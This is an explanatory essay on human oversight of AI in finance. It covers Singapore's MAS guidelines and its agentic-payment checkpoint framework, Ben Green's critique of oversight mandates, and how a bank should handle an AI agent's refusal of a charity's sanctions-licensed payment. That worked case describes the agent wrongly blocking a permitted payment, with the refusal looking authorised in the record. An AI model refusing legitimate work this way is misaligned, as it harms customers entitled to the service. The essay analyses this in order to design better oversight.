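The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. The guidelines list human oversight among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to the risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. A firm also remains accountable for AI it buys from others. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must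 remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* describes stricter expectations for uses such as lending and insurance underwriting, and an inventory that names the people accountable for each system.

The inventory and risk assessments come first, in October 2027. Controls such as human oversight belong to the second phase, which Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* dates to 7 October 2028. In its November 2025 draft, MAS asked firms to give reviewers the necessary capabilities and authority, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. MAS also asked firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue and to document interventions, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The draft went further than Article 14 by including fatigue, which depends on workload.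 Hogan Lovells call the draft non-binding but think it makes MAS more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections.

MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. It has already published a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial firms for agents that take actions such as initiating payments. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a checkpoint between each decision by an agent and its execution. An action goes ahead only after the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. SAFR also covers when to involve a person and what to record, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*.

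Of these instruments, this one fits the bank's problem most closely, but it has the least legal force. Such a checkpoint could reliably stop an agent from releasing a payment without authority. It would be less help to a charity whose payment the agent wrongly refused, because the refusal would look properly authorised and nothing in the record would contradict it.

### Whether oversight duties work

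Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such rules protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on people to judge an algorithm's output reliably and correct its mistakes, which research suggests they cannot do.

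He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews each decision. The algorithm then stays in use, and the official takes the blame when it fails, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review and approve the plan.

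The bail judges' overrides were mostly unhelpful, and pairing people with a more accurate AI produced poor results. Both findings support his first argument. But Allegheny's call workers, who had the original data and the power to decide, corrected many faulty scores. The evidence therefore counts against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't settle whether a well-designed version could.

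In a letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan argues that a bank should be able to name the risk each human checkpoint controls, then collect evidence on whether the checkpoint catches serious problems, changes what the AI agent does or merely adds delay. Pan works for the database company MongoDB, which has an interest in firms automating more. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, so firms have a financial reason to conclude that a checkpoint is unnecessary.

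The duty would have to become more specific. An inspector can check almost nothing about a duty to "remain aware of automation bias", but a reviewer can perform, and an auditor can test, a duty such as "Before finally refusing a payment for lack of a licence, ask the customer for one and record the reply." The bank could also measure the results with seeded cases, pooling its reviewers' scores to get a more precise figure. If three reviewers together catch 126 of 180 planted errors, their success rate is 70%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 77%. A bank that had promised its supervisor 80% would know it was falling short.

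Green could accept nearly all of this, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about what the bank must do when the evidence is bad. Measurement answers much of his criticism if the bank must then give reviewers more time, restrict the agent or switch it off, but if the bank can file the result and carry on, measurement becomes another way to make a flawed system look respectable. None of the AI instruments described here sets a minimum success rate for reviewers.

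A firm also cannot measure accuracy on judgements that have no correct answer, such as what a supervisor will tolerate. For these judgements, Green's objection still applies, and the firm should be cautious about telling customers that human review protects them.

### Releasing the charity's payment

For the charity, sanctions law matters more than any of the rules on AI. If the bank is British, the Treasury's sanctions office can fine it for a breach without proving that it knew or suspected it was breaking the law. A relationship manager's honest belief that the charity has a licence would therefore not protect the bank. Before anyone releases the payment, the file should contain:

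- a copy of the licence, and a note of who at the issuing authority confirmed it and when
- a comparison of the licence with the payment, covering the parties, purpose, amount, dates and any conditions
- the agent's recommendation and the reason for departing from it
- the names of the person proposing the release and the person approving it, with the time of each decision.

The reason for releasing a payment should be one that any other charity could use, such as "licence in force and covers this payment", rather than "long-standing customer". The manager's telephone call and the supervisor's remark about blanket blocking are not grounds for release. The call still belongs in the file as the reason somebody made enquiries, and the remark belongs there too if it influenced the decision to look again.

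The relationship manager should not sign, because he looks after the customer and supplied the first report. Khuperkar's *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments* describes a long-standing control in Indian banking under which the person who initiates a transaction never approves it. He suggests that an AI agent could propose an action and a named person approve it. Here the agent has proposed a refusal, so the reviewer who obtained the licence should propose the release, and a second sanctions officer authorised by the bank should approve it. That officer needs to see the licence itself, since a summary could repeat any mistake the reviewer made. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but no AI rule described here requires two signatures on a payment, so the bank would be adopting this as its own safeguard.

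Green's criticism applies if the second officer has three minutes to review each request and has never refused one. Her signature would then only add another person to blame. The bank could test whether she reviews requests properly by occasionally sending her a proposed release with an expired licence attached, and having software block the payment if she approved it.

Refusing a payment also needs care. The agent can initially block the payment without anyone's signature, provided it also asks the charity for a licence. Once the charity sends something new, a named officer should read it and decide. If the licence does not cover the payment, the officer should record which term the payment failed to meet and tell the charity, which may be able to ask the authority for an amendment.

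The charity's supplier will cancel the medicine order on Friday. By then, the bank may have a copy of the licence but no confirmation from the authority. Releasing the money would then be lawful if the licence is genuine and covers the payment, but the bank would bear the risk of being wrong. A senior sanctions officer should therefore decide whether to release it and record why. If the bank has only the manager's account of a telephone call, nobody should approve the payment.
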